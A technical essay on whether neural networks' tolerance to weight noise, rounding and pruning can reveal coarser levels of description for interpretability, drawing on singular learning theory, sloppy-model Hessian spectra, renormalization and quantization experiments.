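The network f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x) has two weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, because ReLU(100x) is 100 times ReLU(x). The target output for an input of 1 is 1, and the loss is the squared error. At (1, 1) the trace of the Hessian is 4, so noise of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02, a typical output error of 0.14. At (100, 0.01) the trace is 20,000, and the same noise raises the loss by about 100. The typical error is 10, because the first weight multiplies any error in the second by 100.

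Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this into a general objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights into a layer by α and divide all the weights out of it by α without changing any output. They prove that this rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided there was some curvature to begin with. A network that tolerates noise well can therefore be rescaled into one that computes exactly the same thing and tolerates almost none. Raw noise tolerance can't identify the right level of description, because it would assign different levels to these two networks even though they compute the same thing.

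If the noise is proportional to the size of each weight, the pairs (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) tolerate the same amount, but the result depends on another arbitrary choice. In the pentagon network from earlier, rotating all the arrows leaves every output unchanged but alters the effect of proportional noise. If an arrow lies along one axis, one of its two weights is zero and receives no noise, so the noise changes only the arrow's length. If the arrow lies diagonally, some of the noise changes its direction instead. Noise of a fixed size is unaffected by rotation but sensitive to rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a similar problem with repaired measures of flatness, which can still change under other kinds of rescaling, such as neuron by neuron.

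### Measuring volume instead

A better reply is to count the weight settings that work about equally well, rather than measure how far one can move from a particular setting. At (1, 1), the output stays within 0.1 of its correct value if both weights move by up to about 0.049 at once. At (100, 0.01), the limits are about 4.9 and 0.00049. The box of allowed weights is a hundred times longer on one side and a hundred times shorter on the other, so its area is the same, and so is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's number of bits.

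The cancellation is exact only because there is one weight on each side of the ReLU. If a neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the ten and halving the one leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the volume by 2⁹, which saves 9 bits. Dinh and colleagues also prove that, if weights can be arbitrarily large, the low-loss region around every minimum of a simple ReLU network has infinite volume. In the two-weight example, the good settings form a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and each doubling of w₁ adds the same area to the strip, so its total area is infinite.

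There are two ways around this. One is to consider the whole weight space and ask how likely randomly drawn weights are to compute a given function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* points out that rescaling doesn't change this probability. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives some reason to care about such volumes. For weights drawn by a particular random procedure, Maurer's bound on the extra error on new data is lower when a larger total volume of weight settings fits the training data about as well as the drawn weights or better.

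The other way is to stay near one minimum and ask how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. This is the approach of singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(τ) be the volume of the settings in a small ball around the minimum w* whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than τ. As τ approaches zero,

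V(τ) ≈ c·τ^λ·(−log τ)^{m−1}

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constant c depends on the units of the weights, and m is a positive whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. Specifying the low-loss region then takes about λ·log₂(1/τ) bits, so halving the tolerance takes about λ more bits.

For the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πτ, so λ is 1. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, or half a bit per weight each time τ is halved. In the two-weight ReLU network, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √τ, so λ is ½. Moving along the strip doesn't change the loss, so only the direction across it contributes to λ. The same is true at (1, 1) and at (100, 0.01).

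Lau and colleagues, who introduced the local version of the coefficient, prove that it does not change under any smooth, invertible change of variables in the weights. Such a change stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers, which can alter c but not λ. This holds only in the limit, however, and at any particular tolerance the volume still depends on c, so rescaling still saves the 9 bits in the example with ten incoming weights. The size of the ball is another choice, although *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging it can never raise λ.

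Nobody can measure a region with billions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by letting the weights wander at random near w*, spending more time where the loss is low:

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the wandering favors low loss. This also tests noise tolerance, but with noise that adapts to the shape of the loss. The weights wander less along steeper directions, and the average extra loss from each direction is 1/(2nβ) regardless of its steepness. Each curved direction in a quadratic bowl therefore adds ½ to the estimate, while perfectly flat directions add nothing.

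The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known from theory. For a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights, trained on handwritten digits, the estimate was only about 1,000, but no one knows the true value.

Loss is also a rather loose test of whether two networks behave the same way. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of weight settings whose output probabilities stay close to the original network's in KL divergence. Those probabilities are closer than loss to what an interpretability researcher wants to preserve.

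### A test on language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to quantization. They first prove that, under idealized assumptions about the data, there is a way of encoding n data points together with a model whose excess length grows as λ·log n. A less formal argument then covers rounding. Rounding d weights with a step h divides weight space into cells of volume about h^d, and a cell should be no larger than the low-loss region. Setting the two volumes equal gives the number of bits per weight:

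b ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/τ)

But a cell can have the right volume and still not fit inside the region. In the two-weight network with τ = 1/256, the formula gives 2 bits per weight, or a square with sides of ¼ if each weight has a range of 1. The strip is less than a tenth wide, and the largest square inside it has sides of about 1/16, so each weight needs 4 bits. Rounding each weight separately can therefore need far more bits than a code that follows the shape of the region.

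Urdshals and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each saved copy, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They then compared this number with the estimated λ. Over the stretches of training they selected, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98. The longer a model trained, the higher its λ and the finer the rounding it needed. Tolerance thus depends partly on how much a model has learned, and a model that tolerates crude rounding may have unused capacity.

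The fit is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and each would correlate with almost anything else that rises. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values, but the fitted lines use the number itself. An increase of 0.5 in the loss is also large. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, this increase reduces the probability a model gives to the correct next token to about 61 percent of its previous value, on average.

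The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds, even for the largest models. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/τ) is 1, so taking the leading term literally would mean that a few hundred bits, about enough to store one short sentence, specify a model with 6.9 billion weights. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that these values are unrealistic and compare estimates only within a single model's training run. The estimates may be low partly because a term in the sampling method stops the weights from moving too far. With the paper's settings and a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature 10 would add only ¼ to the estimate instead of ½, and directions with lower curvature would add even less.

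They also added random noise directly. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher λ mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. The pattern was messier with noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size during training. The rescaling problem therefore matters in practice, and it could easily mislead someone comparing raw noise tolerance between two saved copies of a model.

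### Whether the limit applies to real networks

In the forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorems of singular learning theory but doubts that they describe realistic networks. The theory fixes the number of weights and lets the amount of data go to infinity. Real networks have an enormous number of weights, and Vaintrob argues that the theory's errors with finite data could, in the worst case, be exponentially large in something like that number.

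A second problem is that a tiny change to the loss can remove a perfectly flat direction. If we add 10⁻⁶·(w₁ − w₂)² to the loss of the two-weight network, moving along the strip raises the loss, so λ becomes 1 instead of ½ in the limit of zero tolerance. But for tolerances well above one millionth, the volume within a ball of radius about 1 still shrinks almost as if λ were ½. A measurement at any practical tolerance would therefore give a sensible answer that disagrees with the theoretical coefficient.

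Vaintrob gives a more realistic case, in which a network learns to write a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The theory works well if some of the large matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In matrices from real networks, the singular values often decline gradually, roughly as a power law, and Vaintrob argues that the theory's predictions then fail even as a first approximation.

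Vaintrob concedes that worst-case errors often don't occur in practice, and praises much of the experimental work, including the use of the λ estimate to compare networks that memorize with networks that generalize. The disagreement is mainly about what the estimate means. It seems safest to treat the estimate as a measurement of tolerance at a chosen scale, which may not approximate the limiting exponent.

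### Tolerated steps can add up

Even a perfect measurement of tolerance would not sort weights into classes of interchangeable values. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w and tolerates a change of up to 0.1 in w. Then 1.00 and 1.08 are interchangeable, and so are 1.08 and 1.16, but 1.00 and 1.16 are not. Tolerance is therefore not transitive. Sorting requires transitivity, because 1.08 can't share a class with both 1.00 and 1.16 if those two belong in different classes. Merging all values connected by a chain of tolerable steps doesn't help, because it puts every possible value of w in one class.

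Small changes to many weights can add up in the same way. If a neuron takes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, an error of 0.01 in one weight changes the sum by 0.01. The same error in every weight changes the sum by 10 if the errors all have the same sign, and typically by about 0.3 if the signs are random. This accumulation is why Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box lets all the weights move at once, and it can also make the second step of the argument from weight noise fail.

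With KL divergence, differences accumulate even faster, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance. After ten equal steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, the divergence between the first and last models is about 1, rather than the 0.1 you would get by adding the steps. Urdshals and colleagues need a substitute for transitivity in their proof, so they show that two models within τ of a third are within some fixed multiple of τ of each other.

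Rounding groups weights into classes, but the grid determines which weights share a class. With the step of 0.18 from the earlier quantization example, 0.269 rounds to 0.18 and 0.271 rounds to 0.36, although they differ by only 0.002. Both 0.271 and 0.449 round to 0.36. Shifting the grid slightly would change these groupings without affecting how well the network works.

In a digital chip, by contrast, settled voltages cluster around two values, and the gap between the clusters is wider than the noise. A series of small steps through voltages that occur can't cross this gap, so tolerance sorts the voltages into two classes. The weights of an ordinary language model are usually spread continuously around zero, with no such gaps.

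We can still count bits without natural classes, just as we can count the tiles needed to cover a seamless floor. Where we start laying the tiles affects the position of every seam but hardly changes the number of tiles.

### Bits without variables

A count of this kind could be useful to interpretability researchers as a budget. If a network's behavior requires about 22,000 bits of weight information, an explanation that leaves out most of them had better say where they went. But the budget doesn't indicate what kind of computation the bits describe, and a low count need not mean a simple one. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight that blends the identity function with a random lookup table:

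f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

The identity function f₁ has λ = ½ and the lookup table f₂ has λ = 1/16, so this model needs fewer bits to pick out the random table than the identity function. This happens only because f barely changes when w is near zero. They admit that the example is contrived and think λ may behave better in real networks.

We can also measure λ for part of a network, such as an attention head, but only after deciding that attention heads are the parts to measure. We can't use λ to make that decision, because λ is the same under every smooth, invertible change of variables, including one that replaces a tidy set of weights with scrambled mixtures of them. This invariance is also why λ withstands the rescaling objection. The pentagon network, for example, has the same λ at every angle of rotation, whether we describe it by its five arrows or by the ten entries of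 W.

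## Whether important weight directions separate from unimportant ones

A count of bits combines all the weights into one number, but a network may tolerate large changes along some directions in weight space and almost none along others. If a few directions were clearly more sensitive than the rest, they would be natural candidates for the variables of a coarser description. Physicists have a well-tested way of separating parameters that matter at large scales from those that don't, and some researchers hope to adapt it to neural networks.

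### One step of renormalization

Renormalization is a procedure for finding how a theory changes as one looks at a system in less detail. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into two parts. Coarse-graining averages over the finest variables or removes them, and rescaling changes the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one.

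We start with a long row of independent random numbers, all from the same distribution, with mean m and variance 1. We group them into blocks of two and replace each block with its sum divided by √2, which keeps the variance at 1. This step multiplies the mean by √2. It divides the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, by √2, and halves the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve. After ten repetitions, each block covers 1,024 of the original numbers, the mean is 32 times larger, the skewness is 32 times smaller and the excess kurtosis is 1,024 times smaller.

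A parameter is relevant if it grows under repeated steps, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. Here the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal, and the skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant. Rows that started with quite different distributions end up with blocks that all follow a bell curve. Physicists call this convergence universality. They can justify dropping detail because it fades at a known rate, which lets them work out how little it matters at a given scale.

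Renormalization first discards states, and the parameters shrink as a result. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this state-space compression from parameter-space compression, where behavior depends on only a few combinations of a model's parameters. Adding noise to the weights tests only for parameter-space compression.

### Sloppy models

The Fisher information matrix g measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to different directions in parameter space. If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the predicted probabilities change by a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀgΔ. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions whose effects on this divergence add up. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if the predictions are sensitive to that direction, and the distance one can move along it for a fixed amount of damage is proportional to 1/√λ. The Hessian of the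 loss works the same way near a minimum, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures whose sum determines the average damage from noise.

Suppose the loss is 50(w₁ + w₂)² + 0.005(w₁ − w₂)². The curvature is 200 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0.02 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The weights can therefore move 100 times as far in the second direction for the same increase in loss. But the curvature is about 100 when either weight changes alone, so we couldn't call either of them unimportant.

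Researchers call a model sloppy if its eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, and they call its sensitive directions stiff. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated circuit of three crab neurons with twenty parameters. Its eigenvalues covered a range of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations of parameters could vary about 100,000 times as much as others before having the same effect on the circuit. They point out that the insensitive directions generally don't line up with a system's components. For example, a genetic network in the fruit fly embryo is sloppy, but the fly may still need every gene in it.

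Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, investigated where sloppiness comes from, using two models that physicists already knew how to coarse-grain. In one, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the chances of staying put or moving up to three sites either way, and the data are the numbers of particles at each site after t steps. After one step all seven eigenvalues are equal, because each parameter directly sets the count at one site. After more steps they spread out roughly as

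λ_n ∝ t²·(N²/Dt)^{n+½},  n = 0, 1, 2, …

where N is the longest hop and D is the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the particles spread. The eigenvalue for the rate at which particles appear or vanish grows as t^{3/2}, and the one for drift grows as t^{1/2}. The eigenvalue for the diffusion constant falls as t^{−1/2}, the one for skewness as t^{−3/2}, and later ones fall faster still. Creation, drift and diffusion are exactly the three terms of the standard diffusion equation. Diffusion keeps its place although it becomes harder to measure, because random motion always has some and everything below it fades faster.

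The other model was the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 parameters, for an external magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins, and simulated a 64 by 64 grid at the critical temperature, where fluctuations occur at every scale. They then observed only half of the spins, in a checkerboard pattern, then half of those, and so on. The two largest eigenvalues hardly shrank, while the others shrank at every step. The two largest belong to the external field and the distance from the critical temperature, which are the two relevant parameters in renormalization theory.

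When Machta and colleagues observed the two models in full detail, neither was sloppy. They coarsened only the observations, not the parameters, so the same parameter could be important for one measurement and negligible for another. Similarly, the weight directions that affect a language model's exact output probabilities may differ from those that affect which answer it gives.

### What a gap would settle

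Moving the weights by 0.1 along a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by 0.005λ. If the eigenvalues are 100, 50, 20 and then nothing above 0.001, three directions matter whether we tolerate an increase of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, because the gap after the third eigenvalue is so large. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, the same three tolerances give two, three and four directions. When eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale like this, the number of important directions depends on the tolerance the investigator chooses.

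The eigenvalues for the hopping particles are evenly spaced, since each is smaller than the previous one by roughly the same factor, Dt/N². But that factor grows with time. Waiting 100 times as long makes it 100 times larger, and eventually realistic measurements could detect only the first few terms. Physics gets its clean cutoffs from this large ratio between the scale of the observations and the scale of the parts. Machta and colleagues say that models in many other sciences have no such separation of scales and can't be reduced in the same systematic way. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) finds no clear cutoff between stiff and sloppy parameters in earlier work, so it uses the convention that a model is sloppy if its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest.

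The rescaling objection also applies to gaps between eigenvalues. For example, a network could consist of two copies of the two-weight ReLU network from the previous section, each with its own input and a single nonzero eigenvalue of 4. Rescaling one copy can raise its eigenvalue to 20,000, which creates a large gap between the eigenvalues of two directions that matter equally.

### Measured spectra

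The early results concerned networks with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated that in very wide networks most Fisher eigenvalues are close to zero while the largest is enormous. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) found that the number of outliers matches the number of outputs, so in random networks with ten outputs, the ten largest eigenvalues formed a separate group. Because these networks were untrained, such a gap is not evidence of learned structure.

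Bauer and colleagues measured a trained 20-layer image classifier with about 270,000 weights, which sorts small pictures into ten classes. It again had about as many large eigenvalues as classes. Below them, the density of eigenvalues was close to 1/λ, so there were about as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, with no obvious lower limit. There was a rough gap below the large eigenvalues, but it is little use for interpretability because the ten directions above it, one for each class, reflect the number of classes and show very little about how the network chooses among them.

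The spectrum also depended on training and the task. As training went on, moderate eigenvalues became rarer and the tail of small ones grew. Bauer and colleagues also shuffled the labels, so that the network had to memorize arbitrary answers. It still reached perfect accuracy, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, argue that the sloppiness of networks comes mainly from the data. They build on an experiment that tracked the predictions of many image classifiers, with 0.6 million to 50 million weights, throughout training. Fifty dimensions captured 98 percent of the differences between those predictions, by the experiment's measure. Linear models trained on the same images moved through a similar region. Mao and colleagues show mathematically, for linear models, that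 the number of dimensions needed depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the input data fall off, the size of the initial weights and the number of training steps. In their samples of images, text and birdsong, the data eigenvalues were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. This weakens the case that sloppiness points to mechanisms, because it also appears in linear models, which have no hidden mechanism to find.

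*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of trained language models follow a power law, declining smoothly without a gap. The power law also helped predict how well a language model would generalize as training progressed, so its shape evidently changes with training. By contrast, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes the typical spectrum as distinct clusters, with a large bulk near zero and a few isolated outliers. Arjevani attributes the clusters to the network being slightly less symmetric than a nearby version of itself, and applies this account to transformers among other architectures.

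These descriptions may conflict less than they seem. If a million eigenvalues follow the rule 1000/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then ten of them are at least 100 and 99.9 percent are 1 or less. The eigenvalues look like a bulk with outliers when plotted on ordinary axes, but form a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, show that such measurements are sensitive to how far the weights are moved. They estimate curvature by moving the weights a small distance in opposite directions and comparing the slopes of the loss. For Pythia-160M, they found clear outliers when this distance was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers. Rounding errors dominate when the distance is too small, and too large a distance averages the curvature over a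 wide region. Using 30 times as much data made little difference, and the larger Pythia-1.4B gave fairly consistent results across the range that worked.

They also produced a spectrum for an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, which they call "only indicative". It came from ten iterations, each of which adds one estimated eigenvalue, so it can't show whether the spectrum has a gap. Some of the eigenvalues were large and negative, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss for that text. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates hundreds of eigenvalues for a model with 70 billion weights, but only the leading ones.

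The evidence so far for language models points to a few outliers at some scales of measurement and a smooth decline, rather than a clean break between directions that matter and directions that don't. If the rule of one outlier per class carried over, Pythia could have about 50,000 outliers, one for each token in its vocabulary. Since a few tokens are very common and most are rare, those outliers might well blend into the tail.

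Even a clean break between large and small eigenvalues would describe only the effects of small changes to the weights. The weights can move a little along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue without harm, but the network may still depend on their having a large value along that direction, so we can't infer that deleting it would be safe.

### Locality and repetition

Averaging over blocks works well in a magnet partly because every spin has definite neighbors, which it affects more strongly than distant spins. The same couplings also apply everywhere, so a few new numbers describe every block after each step. Neurons within a layer have no natural order to indicate which ones to group. If we grouped them anyway, every group would have its own parameters, and we would still have a long list of them. Transformers do apply the same weights at every token position, but attention can link positions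 that are far apart.

Layers come in a definite order, but they may not be self-contained. If they were fairly self-contained, changing the weights in one layer should have little effect on the slope of the loss with respect to the weights in another. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a Qwen model with 28 layers. They picked random directions in weight space and compared the full effect of a change in each direction on each layer's slopes with the part that came from that layer's own weights. Ignoring the other layers gave an average error of 94 percent of the full effect. In a coding model with 24 layers, the full effect and the part from the layer's own weights hardly pointed in the same direction, except in the last layer.

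*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites reports that the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal in GPT-2 and another small language model, meaning that weights interact mainly within their own block. It compares the sizes of individual blocks, whereas a random direction adds up contributions from all the other layers. If 27 other layers each contributed half as much as the layer's own weights, in unrelated directions, the error would be about 94 percent. Still, interactions half as large as the layer's own are far from negligible.

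Physicists can choose the wrong blocks too. Greenspan and colleagues mention that deleting spins from a two-dimensional Ising model gives an exact description, but one that links spins over long distances. Removing the long links by hand makes the description local again but no longer exact.

An earlier forum post, *renormalization roadmap*, by Greenspan with input from Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, concedes that neural networks lack a hierarchy of scales separated by many orders of magnitude. It also isn't settled which end of the hierarchy is coarse. The post treats training as adding fine structure to a simple starting description. A commenter objected that a network generalizes by discarding irrelevant detail, so the direction should be reversed. Greenspan replied that both pictures are possible, depending on what "scale" means. The reply about attention was that long-range links change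 the kind of renormalization needed but don't rule it out.

### The case for trying anyway

Greenspan, Vaintrob, Rosas and colleagues object that current interpretability tools offer no guarantee about what they leave out. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations well on average and still miss something that matters. The researchers want guarantees that, given a coarse description, no change confined to the irrelevant directions can alter a chosen behavior by more than ε. Unlike measurements of average tolerance, such a bound would cover changes chosen to do damage as well as random noise. The researchers don't claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense.

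They also hope to avoid committing to one atomic unit. For example, a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary may have a single feature for scientists, which splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows. In their view, neither dictionary is the right one, and the task is to describe how each level relates to the next.

Renormalization is an attractive way to think about levels, but researchers still have to choose the units. As its proponents describe it, a renormalization scheme for networks takes as inputs a set of features, a notion of scale with a cutoff, the behaviors to preserve and an acceptable error. It would then rank those features and bound the effect of the ones it drops, so a poor set of features would produce a ranking of poor features.

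Among the ways a scheme could fail, Greenspan and colleagues list "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still determine some large-scale behavior. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one input out of a million triggers harmful behavior, and that some direction in weight space has a curvature of 1,000 on those inputs and none on the rest. Its average curvature would be 0.001, deep in the tail of the spectrum. They therefore stress choosing carefully which behaviors to preserve. They propose building a toy model of renormalization and a general tool for real networks, but leave both to future work.

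The most concrete result so far comes from Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They study very wide networks that are close to a simple, exactly solvable limit. In that limit one can split the function a network should learn into modes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whose eigenvalues λ_k fall as a power law. After training on P examples, the network has learned a fraction

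λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k, where κ is the noise level in training. Each renormalization step removes the highest-numbered modes, which are the hardest to learn, and rescales the rest.

If λ_k = 1/k² and P/κ = 10,000, the network learns 80 percent of mode 50, half of mode 100 and 20 percent of mode 200. So there is a gradual cutoff near mode 100, even though the spectrum has no gap. With four times as many examples, the cutoff moves to mode 200.

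Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a small correction to the solvable case and ask whether it grows or shrinks. In physics, a single exponent, the scaling dimension, determines how fast a term grows or shrinks. Without locality and repeated structure, that exponent is no longer well defined, so they replace it with an interval. They can still classify corrections as relevant or irrelevant, and for the networks they study, the solvable theory becomes accurate when there is enough data. The method predicts how a network's error falls as the training set grows. Its modes are functions of the input, averaged over many possible trained networks, so they don't identify neurons, directions or parameter components in any particular network.

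## What quantization and pruning leave unchanged and what they alter

Engineers routinely quantize and prune trained networks so that they take fewer computing resources to run. Their experiments are the largest body of evidence on how well networks tolerate changes to their weights, although most report only a benchmark score before and after. The scores usually stay about the same, which supports the first step of the argument from weight noise. More detailed measurements of the same networks count against the second and third steps.

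### What current models tolerate

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models from the company Cloudflare, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights. These models answer a question by choosing from a fixed list of options. The test put 31,275 questions from twelve public benchmarks to each 16-bit original and to four rounded versions of it. The larger model, which got 83.7 percent right at 16 bits, changed as follows:

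| Format | Bits | Accuracy change (points) | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | −0.07 | 264 | 126 | 104 |
| FP8 | 8 | −0.11 | 520 | 241 | 208 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | −0.02 | 1,000 | 436 | 430 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | −0.65 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 |

The remaining changes were from one wrong option to another. Only the last accuracy change is clearly different from zero. The FP8 and NVFP4 versions round activations as well as weights, so the two 4-bit rows aren't quite the same test. The smaller model lost 0.36 points with Q4_K_M and 0.95 with NVFP4.

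Model performance drops quickly below 4 bits. According to *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025), earlier methods often produce nearly random output at 2 or 3 bits. The paper's method selects a small fraction of the weights for their importance to a particular task and keeps them at 16 bits, which nearly doubled the 2-bit score on school math problems. So which weights need high precision depends partly on the task.

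Pruning is riskier than rounding. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measures the damage as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's next-token predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The paper tested Wanda, a pruning method that considers both the size of a weight and the strength of its usual input, on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Deleting 30 percent of the weights raised perplexity from 17.7 to 20.9, and deleting half raised it to 53.1. When Borobia and colleagues instead deleted the smallest half of the weights, perplexity rose to 2,583. No single sparsity level is safe for a model, because the damage depends heavily on which weights are deleted.

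### Models trained on a coarse grid

Rounding can reveal a coarser level of abstraction only if the weights are more precise than the grid they are rounded to. Kimi K3's weights are already on a 4-bit grid, so rounding them to it again changes nothing, and that grid is their lowest level. Finding a coarser level would require perturbing the weights further, for instance by rounding them to 3 bits.

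Training can also use low precision from early on. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens using 4-bit arithmetic. The model's loss and most of its benchmark scores stayed close to those of a model trained at 8 bits. The benchmarks ran at 16 bits, so they show that training can work with 4-bit arithmetic, but not that the finished weights lie on a 4-bit grid. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) leaves larger runs and later stages of training as open questions.

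Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that, as far as loss is concerned, precision and the number of weights can substitute for each other. N weights at P bits are worth about

N_eff = N(1 − e^{−P/γ})

full-precision weights, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. If γ were 3, a 4-bit weight would be worth 0.74 of a full-precision one, and an 8-bit weight 0.93. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies the same idea to training at very low precision, with models of up to 3.9 billion weights.

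This effective count measures how much a network can learn, not how many parts it has. A 4-bit network has as many weights as a 16-bit network of the same design, connected in the same way. The Q4_K_M version of Cloudflare's larger model takes up 16.6 gigabytes instead of 54, but a researcher still has 27 billion weights to explain. Pruning does remove connections, but removing half of them would still leave 13.5 billion.

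### Answers that change while the score holds

The Q4_K_M version changed 1,000 answers but gave only six fewer correct ones than the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this effect and named the changes flips. In older models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, most rounding methods changed accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points while flipping up to 13.6 percent of answers between right and wrong. On multi-step math problems, some methods flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers.

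The gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. On a broad knowledge test, one 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of the largest Llama 2 model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. If a model with these rates originally got 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 33 right answers and 46 wrong ones would change. If half of those 46 became right, the score would fall by only about one percentage point.

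Some answers change for reasons other than rounding. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same NVFP4 version of the larger model with identical settings, and up to 22 of 2,400 answers changed. Rounding to NVFP4 changed 136. On the full set of questions, running the 16-bit original on different software changed about 155 answers, so more than half of the 264 changes for Q8_0 may not be due to rounding. No description of the weights could predict which answers change after a restart, but these are a small minority of the changes at 4 bits.

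Whether the larger model tolerates rounding to Q4_K_M therefore depends on the behavior, inputs and threshold we specify. It does if we measure the average score and allow a change of half a point. If we instead require that at most 1 percent of individual answers change, the model fails, because 3.2 percent changed. It passes this stricter test on the 19,233 questions where the original was at least 90 percent confident, with only four changed answers. A description that left out everything finer than the 4-bit grid would predict this model's average score very well but get about 1,000 of its individual answers wrong.

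Pruning can change how a model reaches its answers, even when it has little effect on accuracy. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 points on school math problems, but its written reasoning on them grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On much harder competition problems, it lost 14 points.

### Close calls and unusual inputs

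A simple model predicts which answers flip. Suppose rounding adds a random error with standard deviation σ to the margin m. The answer flips if the error is negative and larger than m, which has probability

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This is 16 percent when the margin equals σ and about 2 percent when it is twice σ. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score how good a response is. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89 percent of the flips had a margin below 2σ. The formula did less well on chat models that acted as judges. For one of them it predicted flips in 23.6 percent of cases, and the real figure was 37.6 percent.

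Rounding also has systematic effects. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies a small model that makes decisions in a single pass, rounding lowered all the margins by roughly the same amount, which grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, and also added noise. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared rounded models with a baseline that loses the same accuracy through random mistakes. Reordering the options changed the rounded models' answers no more often than expected from the baseline. But at 4 bits, a model with 0.6 billion weights had a skew toward certain answer positions of 0.53, compared with 0.06 for the baseline. Treating rounding as random weight noise can therefore underestimate its effects.

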